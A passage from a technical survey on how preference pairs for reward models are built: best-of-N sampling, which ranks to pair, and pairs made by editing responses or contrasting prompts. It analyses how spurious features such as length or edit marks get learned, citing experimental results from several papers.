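|---|---|---|---|---|---|
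| Worst | 1/4 | 1/16 | log(1/4) = −1.39 | 1/256 | log(1/64) = −4.16 |
| Third | 2/4 | 3/16 | log(3/4) = −0.29 | 15/256 | log(15/64) = −1.45 |
| Second | 3/4 | 5/16 | log(5/4) = 0.22 | 65/256 | log(65/64) = 0.02 |
| Best | 1 | 7/16 | log(7/4) = 0.56 | 175/256 | log(175/64) = 1.01 |

The learned gap between the best explanation and the second best is 0.34 for N = 2 and 0.99 for N = 4, whether the best is slightly better or vastly better. The true scores affect the result only through the ranking, because the judge makes no mistakes that would reveal how close two responses are. The size of each gap depends on N and on how often the model samples each response.

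When there are many possible responses, each of them unlikely, the learned reward is close to (N − 1)·log F plus a constant. This reward varies widely among poor responses but hardly at all among excellent ones. The median response scores about 0.69 × (N − 1) below the best, while the entire top percentile spans only about 0.01 × (N − 1).

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N samples, the learned reward is close to N − 1 times the log-odds of the response's percentile F, or (N − 1)·log(F / (1 − F)). This stretches both ends of the scale equally. If the samples' true scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the learned reward is a linear function of the true score. With other distributions, differences in learned reward are not proportional to differences in true score.

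### Why pairs from one candidate set have no finite target

Real pipelines take both responses from the same N candidates. The chosen response then outranks the rejected one in every pair, so the dataset never contains the same two responses with opposite labels. As with unanimous labels, no finite score gap minimises the loss, and the scale of the final reward depends on whatever stops the scores from growing.

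When the rejected response is sampled independently of the N candidates, it sometimes outranks the chosen one. This happens with probability at most 1/(N + 1), and close to that when there are many possible responses, so at N = 4 the worse response is labeled as chosen in roughly a fifth of pairs. These reversals keep the reward gaps finite, but the scale of the gaps depends on N and the sampling probabilities rather than on anyone's uncertainty about quality.

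Best-vs-Random and Best-vs-Worst pairs from one candidate set therefore both train the model to score the better response in each pair as far above the other as possible. They differ only in how often each comparison occurs. The shares below are for four equally likely responses and exclude sets where both responses in the pair are identical.

| Comparison | N = 2 | Best-vs-Random, N = 4 | Best-vs-Worst, N = 4 |
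|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second | 16.7% | 23.7% | 5.6% |
| Best and third | 16.7% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Best and worst | 16.7% | 23.7% | 43.7% |
| Second and third | 16.7% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Second and worst | 16.7% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Third and worst | 16.7% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if all rewards lie between −B and B, the fit to Best-vs-Random pairs approaches the fit to the corresponding independent pairs as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two fits' reward gaps is at most c/(N − 1), for some constant c. For Best-vs-Worst, it is at most c·ρ^N, where ρ is less than 1. The proof first shows that the two ways of making pairs produce nearly the same distribution when N is large, so their average losses are nearly equal for every bounded reward. Bounded gaps also keep the loss's curvature above a positive minimum, so the minimisers are nearly equal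 too.

These rates guarantee less than they seem to. For B = 5, the constant c includes a factor of about 22,000, for the same reason that the previous section's accuracy bound was weak at that scale. The exponential rate for Best-vs-Worst also depends on the candidates almost always including the best and worst possible responses. With four equally likely responses, ρ is 3/4 and ρ^16 is 0.01, but if the best response has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, ρ^64 is still 0.94.

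The target also grows with N while the bound stays fixed. In the example, the gap between the best and worst responses in the independent case is 5.2 at N = 4 and 11.0 at N = 8. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10, so they can't reach the second gap. Two bounded fits can then agree because both have reached the bound, even though neither matches the formula.

### What changes as N grows

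The choice of N affects both the margin and the connectivity of the data, which the previous section introduced. With an independent rejected response, the learned gap between responses y and y′ is

N·log(F(y) / F(y′)) plus a term that stays bounded as N grows.

All margins therefore grow roughly in proportion to N.

The comparison graph becomes less connected because the chosen response is nearly always one of the best. Pukdee and colleagues describe what the graph looks like when N is very large. If the rejected response is drawn independently, the graph approaches a star, in which the best response is compared with each of the others. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and the worst.

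A star is far less harmful than a single edge because it still connects every response to every other through the centre. In the four-response example, if each response has a free score and the test covers all six pairs equally, connectivity is 1 at N = 2 for both kinds of pair. With Best-vs-Random pairs, it falls to 0.67 at N = 4 and levels off at 0.50. With Best-vs-Worst pairs, it falls to 0.51 at N = 4 and 0.015 at N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues' general bounds don't capture this difference well. Their upper bound for the independent case includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, so it can't be used to show that connectivity approaches zero.

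They combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy. The bound's penalty for estimation error is proportional to 1/(N²λ), where λ is the connectivity, and is also divided by p(1 − p) at the largest gap the model allows. If p(1 − p) stayed fixed, a larger N would help whenever connectivity fell more slowly than 1/N². But the theorem assumes that the model can represent the target reward, whose range grows with N, so the largest gap must grow too, which shrinks p(1 − p). In the example, the target's own largest gap limits p(1 − p) to at most 0.006 at N = 4 and 0.00002 at N = 8. The low information in large gaps may therefore reduce accuracy as much as the loss of connectivity does.

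They advise using a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful, putting the saved effort into more pairs. This advice counts each best-of-N choice as one label, which suits a judge who can pick the best at a glance.

### Experiments on the size of N

Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off on the same kind of synthetic data as in their earlier work. They used independent rejected responses, sampled all items equally often and tested on all pairs equally, with 20 random seeds. Larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. Connectivity fell as N rose, as expected, but the information in each label also fell, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

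A second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the best response and also labelled the test pairs. The learned reward model was a linear layer on a frozen copy of Llama, and the results are averages over three seeds. Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, and the advantage shrank as pairs were added. This time, small N caught up with large N but never overtook it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all possible responses evenly. There may also have been too little data for a crossover to appear.

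In this experiment, training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, so the best choice depends on which resources are most limited.

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Best-of-N choices | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Two-way comparisons, if the judge sees two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

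The larger N saves effort only if picking the best of 16 responses takes less than four times as much effort as comparing two. That may be true for thumbnails, but it seems unlikely for essays. If the judge compares responses pair by pair, N = 2 requires less generation and less judging.

Best-vs-Worst beat Best-vs-Random when pairs were scarce, and the two performed about equally when there were many. This is consistent with the idea that wide margins help most when the estimated gaps are imprecise. The broad pattern for N also held with responses from Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models, though results varied more between runs at small sample sizes.

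### Placing samples between the responses that matter

Raising N widens every margin. The formula N·log(F(y) / F(y′)) also shows that a particular margin widens when more of the samples rank between y′ and y. Pukdee and colleagues use the term "between mass" for F(y) − F(y′), the share of samples that rank above y′ and no higher than y. They recommend sampling more responses whose quality lies between the ones the reward model needs to tell apart. For safety, that means plenty of mediocre answers, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For mathematics, it means plausible solutions that contain a mistake.

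However, percentile ranges of equal width don't always add the same margin. With an independent rejected response, each unit increase in N widens the gap between the 10th and 20th percentiles by 0.69, but the gap between the 80th and 90th by only 0.12. If the rejected response is the worst of N, both gaps grow by 0.81, while the gap between the 45th and 55th percentiles grows by 0.40. Increasing N therefore widens the gaps most at the bottom of the range in the first design, and at both ends in the second.

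To test the recommendation, Pukdee and colleagues changed how often the sampler kept responses from a chosen band of scores. Each band covered 30 percentiles. Upsampling made responses in the band five times as likely relative to the rest, which raised their share of the samples from 30% to about 68%. Downsampling made them one-fifth as likely, which cut their share to about 8%. They then made 512 Best-vs-Random pairs with N = 4 from each altered distribution, trained a reward model, and repeated this with ten seeds.

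| Dataset | What raised accuracy | What lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Fewer middle-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Fewer middle-to-high-scoring responses | More middle-to-high-scoring responses |

The safety result fits the recommendation best. The test pairs set harmful responses against acceptable ones, and adding low-scoring samples puts more samples between the two in score. The mathematics result needs more explanation, because the recommendation is to add near-correct solutions, but accuracy improved after the researchers removed samples from the middle of the range. They point out that the generator was already strong. Most of its solutions had reward scores around 25, about the same as the correct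 answers in the test pairs, while the wrong answers averaged around 15. The middle of the generator's range was therefore already at the top of the range between wrong and correct answers. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the recommendation is usable only if one knows how the generator's scores compare with those of the test pairs.

### Which ranks to pair

The analysis so far assumes a ranker that never errs. In practice, the ranker is often a model trained on limited data, so the choice of ranks also affects how many labels are wrong. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested several choices of ranks with such a ranker in *West-of-N*. They trained a base model on half of a dataset of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. For prompts from the other half, they sampled 64 summaries each and ran a tournament in which a pairwise model picked the best and the worst. They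 then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human and synthetic pairs.

| Pairs added to half the human data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best and random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The reward model ranks 64 summaries, and the win rate is how often a separate model, trained on held-out human preferences, rates the top one above an ordinary sample.

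Labels on two random samples didn't help, presumably because the ranker often got close pairs wrong. Pairing the best sample with the worst improved both measures, and across the tests it helped at least as much as adding a similar number of human labels. Pairing the best with a random sample lowered accuracy on human pairs but improved the choice among 64 samples. In the UltraFeedback experiment, by contrast, random and worst rejected responses gave similar results once there were many pairs. The model that ranked the responses there also defined the correct answers, so every label was correct and a wider gap between ranks couldn't make the labels more accurate.

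The benefit kept growing up to N = 64 in these experiments. Discarding pairs on which the base model was less confident improved the result further, as did discarding pairs that contained unlikely responses. Pace and colleagues had worried that a large N would favour responses that exploit errors in the ranker, but they saw no decline in this range.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used more samples and found that the extremes can be a poor choice. They trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model is. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about how to train one.

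They used two Llama and two Mistral models and scored the samples with an existing reward model. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 brought no consistent improvement and often made the policies worse. To find out which ranks work better, they picked seven responses from each set of 200: those with the minimum and maximum scores, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on each dataset.

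The best results came from pairing a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean with a chosen response either two standard deviations above it or at the maximum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs at plus and minus two standard deviations gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. That was about 3 points better than the usual pairing of maximum and minimum. Much closer pairs, with the chosen response at plus two standard deviations and the rejected one at plus one, gave only 34.6%.

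Pairing the highest-ranked sample with the lowest-ranked produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss Xiao and colleagues tracked, but not the best policies. They take this as a sign of overfitting. The result is consistent with the fact that pairs a model can already rank confidently carry little information. The worst of 200 samples may also be bad in an unusual way, such as broken formatting, that teaches little about ordinary mistakes.

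Several differences could explain the contrast with West-of-N. Pace and colleagues used up to 64 samples rather than 200, mixed in an equal number of human pairs, and trained a reward model, which only scores responses. A DPO policy also generates them, and its training lowers the probability of the rejected text relative to the chosen text.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose using the highest-scoring of all n samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of just five of them as the rejected one. Larger n improved the policies up to a point, and the rule also worked with a second reward model as the scorer. The paper describes the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The rule's success suggests that the rejected response doesn't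 need an exact score, as long as it is clearly worse than the chosen one and isn't the worst of a large sample.

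## Pairs made by altering a response or its prompt

Sampled responses that are ranked differ in whatever ways the model happens to vary. A designer who wants a particular difference can create it in four common ways: corrupt a good response, improve a weak one, give one model two opposite prompts, or pair a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. In each case the label follows from how the responses were made, so nobody has to compare them.

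### One system of each kind

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues described in the first section, has a language model worsen one attribute of an answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) alters the instruction instead. A language model first answers a user's instruction. Using both the instruction and the answer, it then writes a related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. If the user asked why tides occur, the rejected response might be an accurate account of how sailors read tide tables.

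Wang and colleagues made such pairs for 20,582 reasoning instructions from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used the pairs to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that writes out its reasoning before naming the better response. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgements from the model and kept one whose verdict matched the intended label, or dropped the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept judgements and repeated the process with the improved judge. This judge is not a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the same pairs could train one.

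A pair can also be made by improving a weak response instead of degrading a good one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing little else. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the original answer says that a table lists two Parisian restaurants, and the revision corrects the number to three.

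*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) creates pairs from contrasting prompts, using LLaMA models that had not been trained to follow instructions. It takes two copies of a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply and inserts a short description of the reply in parentheses. One copy asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. The same model continues both, and the reply to the "harmless" copy becomes the chosen response. Lambert's goldfish poems, one written with the letter rule and one without, are another example of pairs made from contrasting prompts.

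The fourth construction assumes that a larger model with more and better sample conversations in its prompt usually gives the better answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked five set-ups, from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with three carefully written sample conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter one with a single conversation. Each set-up answered 10,000 generated queries, and they ranked the answers in the same order as the set-ups.

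The rule often fails, so Kim and colleagues filtered the results. They dropped answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen answer was suspiciously short. They also kept only pairs whose chosen answer scored higher under a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Each ranking of five answers yields ten pairs, so the queries could have produced 100,000 pairs, but the final training set had 13,000. They trained a reward model on this set with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

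### What a clean edit teaches

For a reward with two features, the number of correct facts and the length in hundreds of words, an edit that corrects one fact without changing the length has a feature difference of (1, 0). If a judge prefers the corrected version in 88 of 100 such pairs, the weight on facts must be about 2, because the log-odds of 88% are about 2.

These pairs contain no information about the weight on length. Suppose the reward model compares an answer that has one more correct fact with an answer that is 300 words longer. If the length weight is 0, the reward gap is 2 and the more accurate answer has an 88% chance of being preferred. If the length weight is 1, the gap is 2 − 3 = −1 and the chance falls to 27%. Both weights fit the edited pairs equally well, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help determine which is correct.

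When the two responses in a pair have the same length, the labels don't determine the reward model's weight on length. A linear model that starts with this weight at zero leaves it there, which is a good default if padding is worthless. A neural reward model starts from a language model whose features may mix length with accuracy, so training on accuracy can also change how it scores length. A clean edit therefore keeps the model from learning a false preference about length from the training pairs, but removing a preference that was already there requires pairs in which length varies.

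### When every edit leaves a mark

Real edits rarely change only the intended feature. In the restaurant example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the count, but it also removed a closing question to the user and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. If every revision corrects one fact and adds one such flourish, the difference in correct facts and flourishes is always (1, 1), and the labels determine only the sum of the two weights.

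The split between them depends on which feature is easier to use. Suppose the flourish shows up twice as strongly as the corrected fact in the model's internal features, so that the difference is (1, 2). The labels now fix only

w_fact + 2·w_flourish = 2.

Gradient training from zero moves the weights in proportion to the feature difference, giving w_fact = 0.4 and w_flourish = 0.8. The corrected fact contributes 0.4 to the reward gap, and the flourish contributes 1.6. The model looks accurate on new edited pairs because it still predicts the right 88%. But when a correct answer without a flourish is compared with a wrong answer that has one, the gap is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and the model predicts only a 23% chance that the correct answer is preferred.

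If a rule marks every revision as chosen, the reward model's weights keep growing while their ratios stay the same, so longer training makes the model more confident in the same mistake.

One remedy is to edit in both directions, as Crome does. When the editor improves an answer, the edited text is chosen and the difference is (1, 1). When the editor corrupts an answer, the edited text is rejected. The chosen response then has one more correct fact and one fewer flourish, so the difference is (1, −1). If the judge prefers the more accurate answer 88% of the time in both kinds of pair, the only solution is a weight of 2 on facts and 0 on flourishes.

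This works only if the editor leaves the same mark both times. A language model might add flourishes when it improves a text and clumsy transitions when it corrupts one. The reward model then has three weights to fit from only two kinds of pair, so it can again fit the labels partly by putting weight on the marks. A more direct remedy is to have the editor rewrite answers without changing their accuracy and treat both versions as equally good. Those pairs have a difference of (0, 1), and evenly split labels on them would pull the mark's weight towards zero, whatever the other pairs contain.

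### Learning which generator wrote the text

Pairs made with contrasting prompts or two models work differently, because neither response is a copy of the other. If the two generators produce their responses independently, the dataset fits Bradley-Terry exactly and the reward is the log ratio of the probabilities they assign to a response. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) derived the same reward in a way that makes its meaning clearer, two years before Pukdee and colleagues published their general account of the result.

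Let π₊ be the generator of chosen responses and π₋ the generator of rejected ones. Someone sees two responses, y and y′, in random order and has to work out which generator wrote which. Before reading them, both assignments are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that π₊ wrote y and π₋ wrote y′ is

π₊(y)π₋(y′) / [π₊(y)π₋(y′) + π₊(y′)π₋(y)].

The response from π₊ always carries the "chosen" label, so this is also the probability that y is the chosen one. Setting it equal to sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)) and taking log-odds on both sides gives

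r(y) − r(y′) = log(π₊(y)/π₋(y)) − log(π₊(y′)/π₋(y′)),

so the reward is log(π₊/π₋) plus a constant for each prompt. In other words, the reward model learns to recognise authorship. It learns about quality only to the extent that quality helps to tell the two authors apart.

Suppose 80% of a strong model's answers are correct and 90% are long, while 60% of a weak model's answers are correct and 30% are long. Suppose also that length and correctness are unrelated within each model.

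| Feature | Strong model | Weak model | Reward for having the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 60% | log(4 / 1.5) = 0.98 |
| Long | 90% | 30% | log(9 / 0.43) = 3.04 |

A long wrong answer scores 2.06 higher than a short correct one and wins 89% of their comparisons. Unlike with the clean edit, the data here determine the weight on length, which is 3.04. More pairs only make this estimate more precise.

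Stephan and colleagues checked their formula in a small simulation with 100 possible actions in place of responses. One generator, π₊, favoured actions around 70, and the other, π₋, favoured actions around 40. They fitted a reward to 100 million pairs, and it matched the formula. If both preferences are bell curves of the width they describe, the log ratio rises linearly by 0.06 per action. Action 90 therefore scores 1.2 higher than action 70, although π₊ picks it only two-thirds as often. The highest reward goes to the outputs that are most likely under π₊ relative to π₋, which may be neither typical of π₊ nor especially good.

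Yang and colleagues therefore advise wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, so that the replies differ in the desired attribute and in as little else as possible. They suggest that designers often gain more from matching the prompts' wording than from sharpening the contrast. In the example above, the reward for length would fall to zero if the prompts made both generators write long answers equally often.

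Kim and colleagues' set-ups are riskier in this respect. They wrote the sample conversations for the top-ranked set-up to be longer as well as more faithful, so length is one clue to which set-up wrote an answer. Their length filter keeps a pair if the chosen answer is longer than either the rejected one or a threshold slightly below the average length for that query. They say this avoids a length bias, and it is milder than keeping only pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. But every pair the filter removes has a chosen answer no longer than the rejected one, so filtering can only increase the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen.

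The construction of Wang and colleagues uses the same mathematics to better effect. Both responses come from one model doing its best, so its general habits should appear in both. If the model opens 70% of all its answers with a friendly phrase, the phrase contributes log(0.7/0.7) = 0 to the reward. What remains is how much better the text fits this question than a neighbouring one. Some marks may survive, because the model writes the rejected answer under a different prompt and after seeing the chosen one. A designer can check for them by training a second reward model with the questions hidden. If it still picks the chosen response much more than half the time on new pairs, it must be using marks in the text. (The check suits these pairs particularly well. With factual corruptions, a model could spot the error without seeing the question.)

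### When the generators are not independent

The exact result requires the two responses to be independent given the prompt, and small details of a pipeline can break that independence. Of the four systems, only part of RLCD fully meets this requirement.

| System | Are the two responses independent, given the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No, the model sees the chosen answer when it writes the rejected one |
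| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | No, the chosen answer is a revision of the rejected one |
| Yang and colleagues, helpfulness | Yes, every pair uses the same two descriptions |
| Yang and colleagues, harmlessness | No, the two descriptions come from one of 16 matched pairs |
| Kim and colleagues | No, the dataset pools pairs from five set-ups and filters them |

For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 matched pairs of descriptions and picked one pair at random each time, so the wording behind the chosen reply also determines the wording behind the rejected one. Suppose there were only two matched pairs and three possible replies, A, B and C. With the first pair, the positive prompt yields A 80% of the time and the negative prompt yields B 80% of the time. With the second, the positive prompt yields B and the negative prompt yields C, each 80% of the time. Under every prompt, the other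 two replies have a 10% chance each.

Mixing the two kinds of pair equally gives odds of 7.2 for A over B and 7.2 for B over C, which under Bradley-Terry would imply odds of 52 for A over C. The actual odds are 8, so the data fail the cycle test. If the pipeline picked the positive and negative descriptions separately, the odds would be 4.5, 4.5 and 20.25, which fit Bradley-Terry exactly. RLCD's 16 real descriptions resemble one another much more than the ones in this example do, so its misfit is probably small. Picking them separately would remove the misfit, but the wordings of the two prompts would then match less closely.

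The derivation by Stephan and colleagues doesn't cover their own pairs either. Their method, C3PO, adapts a language model to a single sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. The model answers a prompt and then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The revision depends on the original, so the two answers in a pair are not independent draws.

Training on the actual pairs can produce very different rewards from the formula for independent generators. Suppose a weak model's answers contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 correct facts equally often, and an editor adds exactly one correct fact to each. The edited answer wins every pair. The formula uses only the overall frequencies of answers among the chosen and rejected responses. Answers with 1, 2 or 3 facts each make up a quarter of both groups, so the formula would give all three the same reward. Training on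 the actual pairs ranks them correctly because it compares each revision with its own original.

Shuffling the chosen and rejected responses for a prompt discards this information. The single-response classifier of Sun and colleagues also discards it, which makes the classifier a poor substitute for Bradley-Terry on edited pairs.

### Does editing break the Bradley-Terry model?

Pukdee and colleagues give edited pairs as their example of dependence that should make one doubt the Bradley-Terry model, but their theorems support a weaker claim.

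Win rates strictly between 0 and 1 can contradict the Bradley-Terry model only if the comparisons form a loop. Usually, each response is compared only with its own edit, so the comparison graph consists of separate edges and has no loop. The graph also has no loop if five different edits of one answer are each compared with the original, which gives a star, or if an edit is itself edited, which gives a chain.

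Suppose the edits do form loops. Let E(y | y′) be the probability that the editor turns y′ into y, and let π(y′) be the probability that the weak model writes y′ in the first place. The odds that y is chosen over y′ are

π(y′)E(y | y′) / [π(y)E(y′ | y)].

When one multiplies these odds around a loop of three responses, every π appears once above and once below and cancels. The data therefore pass the cycle test exactly when

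E(B | A) · E(C | B) · E(A | C) = E(C | A) · E(B | C) · E(A | B).

The editor must be equally likely to go around the loop in either direction. When responses are several hundred words long, an editor will almost never turn one sampled answer into another, so this condition rarely matters.

A far more common problem arises when an editor only improves text. The edited version is then always labeled better, so no finite score gap fits the pairs. The fixed label causes this rather than the editing, and best-of-N pairs have the same problem.

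The more serious danger is that edited pairs don't determine how a reward model ranks responses from different pairs. Suppose one answer about tides has five correct facts and another has two. Corrupting one fact in each gives a pair with five and four correct facts and a pair with two and one. The four-fact answer is always rejected, and the two-fact answer is always chosen. A reward model that counts correct facts fits both pairs and ranks the four-fact answer above the two-fact answer. One that detects corrupted text fits the pairs equally well but reverses that ranking. The ranking across pairs therefore depends on whether the features the model has learned carry over from edits to ordinary differences between responses.

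Comparing some of the unedited answers with one another would help. If a prompt has ten answers, each with one edited version, nine well-chosen comparisons between the originals would join all 20 responses into one graph. A pipeline that already samples several answers per prompt could get those comparisons by ranking the answers, so edited pairs and ranked pairs are complementary.

### Evidence for small edits

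The argument for small edits is that two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to the label. Suppose a dataset has 50 pairs, and each pair differs at random in 100 irrelevant features. Each feature will agree with the label in 25 pairs on average, but the one that agrees most often will do so in about 34. A flexible reward model can learn to reward that feature. If the edits leave all 100 features unchanged, none of them can agree with the label by chance.

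D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this with an unusually good control. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. One contained CLAIR's revisions. For another, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, and they paired it with Llama's answer. The same strong model therefore wrote the chosen responses in both datasets, but only CLAIR's were revisions of the rejected responses. For the other two datasets, GPT-4 judged either two answers from Llama or existing answers from other models.

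They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several losses and tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The losses included DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and their own APO-zero, which separately raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

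| Dataset | Word overlap within a pair | Characters to change | DPO (June / August test) | APO-zero (June / August test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | 1,108 | +0.6 / +5.1 | +7.7 / +6.0 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39% | 1,258 | +4.0 / +5.2 | +4.7 / +5.4 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | 1,203 | +1.1 / +4.3 | +0.8 / +4.7 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.0 / −3.1 | −1.7 / −4.9 |

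The most informative comparison is between CLAIR, which revises a response, and Stronger Preferred, which writes a new one from scratch. With DPO, CLAIR beat Stronger Preferred by 5.6 points on one test and 8.2 on the other. Stronger Preferred did poorly because of the contrast between its chosen and rejected responses, not because the chosen responses were poor. Training Llama only to imitate those chosen responses raised its scores by 2.5 and 5.1 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset during training, and the curves for the two datasets looked very similar. Checking only held-out pairs of the same kind would therefore not have revealed the problem.

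The case for revisions over ordinary judged samples is weaker. CLAIR's largest gain, 7.7 points, depended on APO-zero. With DPO, pairs of judged Llama answers did better than CLAIR's revisions on the June test and about equally well on the August one. They also gave the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2. Two samples from one model are already fairly similar, and CLAIR's revisions changed over 1,100 characters on average, only 12% less than the average difference between the two Llama answers. That is a small gap given the paper's claim that CLAIR produces the best contrasts by a wide margin.

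These results come from language models trained on the pairs, and may overstate the effect on a reward model. A language model trained on Stronger Preferred has to become more likely to produce texts it would rarely write, while a reward model only has to score them. But irrelevant differences are the same problem for both, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expect them to make reward models less accurate too.

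A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Instead of altering the question, they asked the model for a bad answer to the original one. After one round of training on these pairs, the judge's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges, rose from 75.4 to 80.7. Training on answers to altered questions raised it to 83.8. They don't explain the difference, but it is probably because a model asked to write badly produces obvious flaws, so the judge can pick out the worse answer without checking whether it fits the question.

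### Tests on ordinary pairs

A reward model trained on constructed pairs is useful only if it can also compare responses that nobody altered. Yang and colleagues tested this on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's data. They compared RLCD with RLAIF, in which the same LLaMA model writes two replies to an ordinary prompt and then judges them.

| Model that made the pairs | Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
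|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | RLCD | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLCD | 55.9% | 66.7% |

RLCD did better in every case, but with the larger model its lead on helpfulness almost disappeared. On harmlessness its accuracy was close to chance (50%). The constructed pairs may have been too easy. In an example from the paper, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. The reply to the "harmless" prompt explains why this is a bad idea, while the reply to the "harmful" prompt encourages it. Human-labelled pairs often contain two cautious replies or two careless ones, and learning to detect open malice does little to help a model tell which of the two is better. Yang and colleagues add that the human labels may contain errors.

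The reward model was still useful despite its low accuracy on these pairs. Human raters judged that a language model trained with the 7B version of RLCD gave less harmful replies than one trained with RLAIF, with average scores of 5.6 and 3.4 on an eight-point scale. During such training, the language model can produce replies of very different quality, including openly harmful ones, and the reward model has to tell those apart too.

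The judge trained by Wang and colleagues also improved by very different amounts on different tests.

| Test | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| RewardBench, easy chat | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| HelpSteer2, agreement with human ratings | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with human choices | 77.8 | 78.9 |

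The judge gained 25 points on the hard chat pairs of RewardBench, 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and about 1 point on MT-Bench, where it was slightly worse after the fourth round than before training. The large gain on the hard chat pairs would make sense if the worse answer in them is often fluent but misses the question, which is exactly the mistake in the training pairs. The gain on HelpSteer2 is the best evidence here that the training carries over to responses that nobody constructed. MT-Bench may have left less room for improvement, since GPT-4 agreed with the human choices only 79.1% of the time.

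Kim and colleagues tested their reward model on 221 choices between a better and a worse response, written to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better response 76% of the time overall (with a standard error of about 3 points because the set is small), 79% on honesty and 67% on harmlessness. Its training pairs came entirely from LLaMA models without instruction training, so neither response in a pair needed to be very good. A developer without access to a strong model can therefore still build useful pairs. However, the filter trained on StackExchange added some outside judgement, so the rule of thumb about model size doesn't fully explain the result.

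## Labels supplied by a model or fixed by construction

The label on a preference pair can come from a person who read both responses, from a model acting as judge, or from the procedure that made the pair, for example when a pipeline marks every corrupted copy as rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss treats all three kinds of label alike, but they differ greatly as evidence of what people prefer.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats each human annotator as a random draw from the population, so if 70% of people prefer A to B, an annotator's label favours A with probability 0.7. Individual human labels are therefore noisy, and published ones may have been filtered fairly heavily. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared most pairs on a six-step scale. Their agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's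 kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three closest annotations for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even these disagreed widely or averaged out to no preference.

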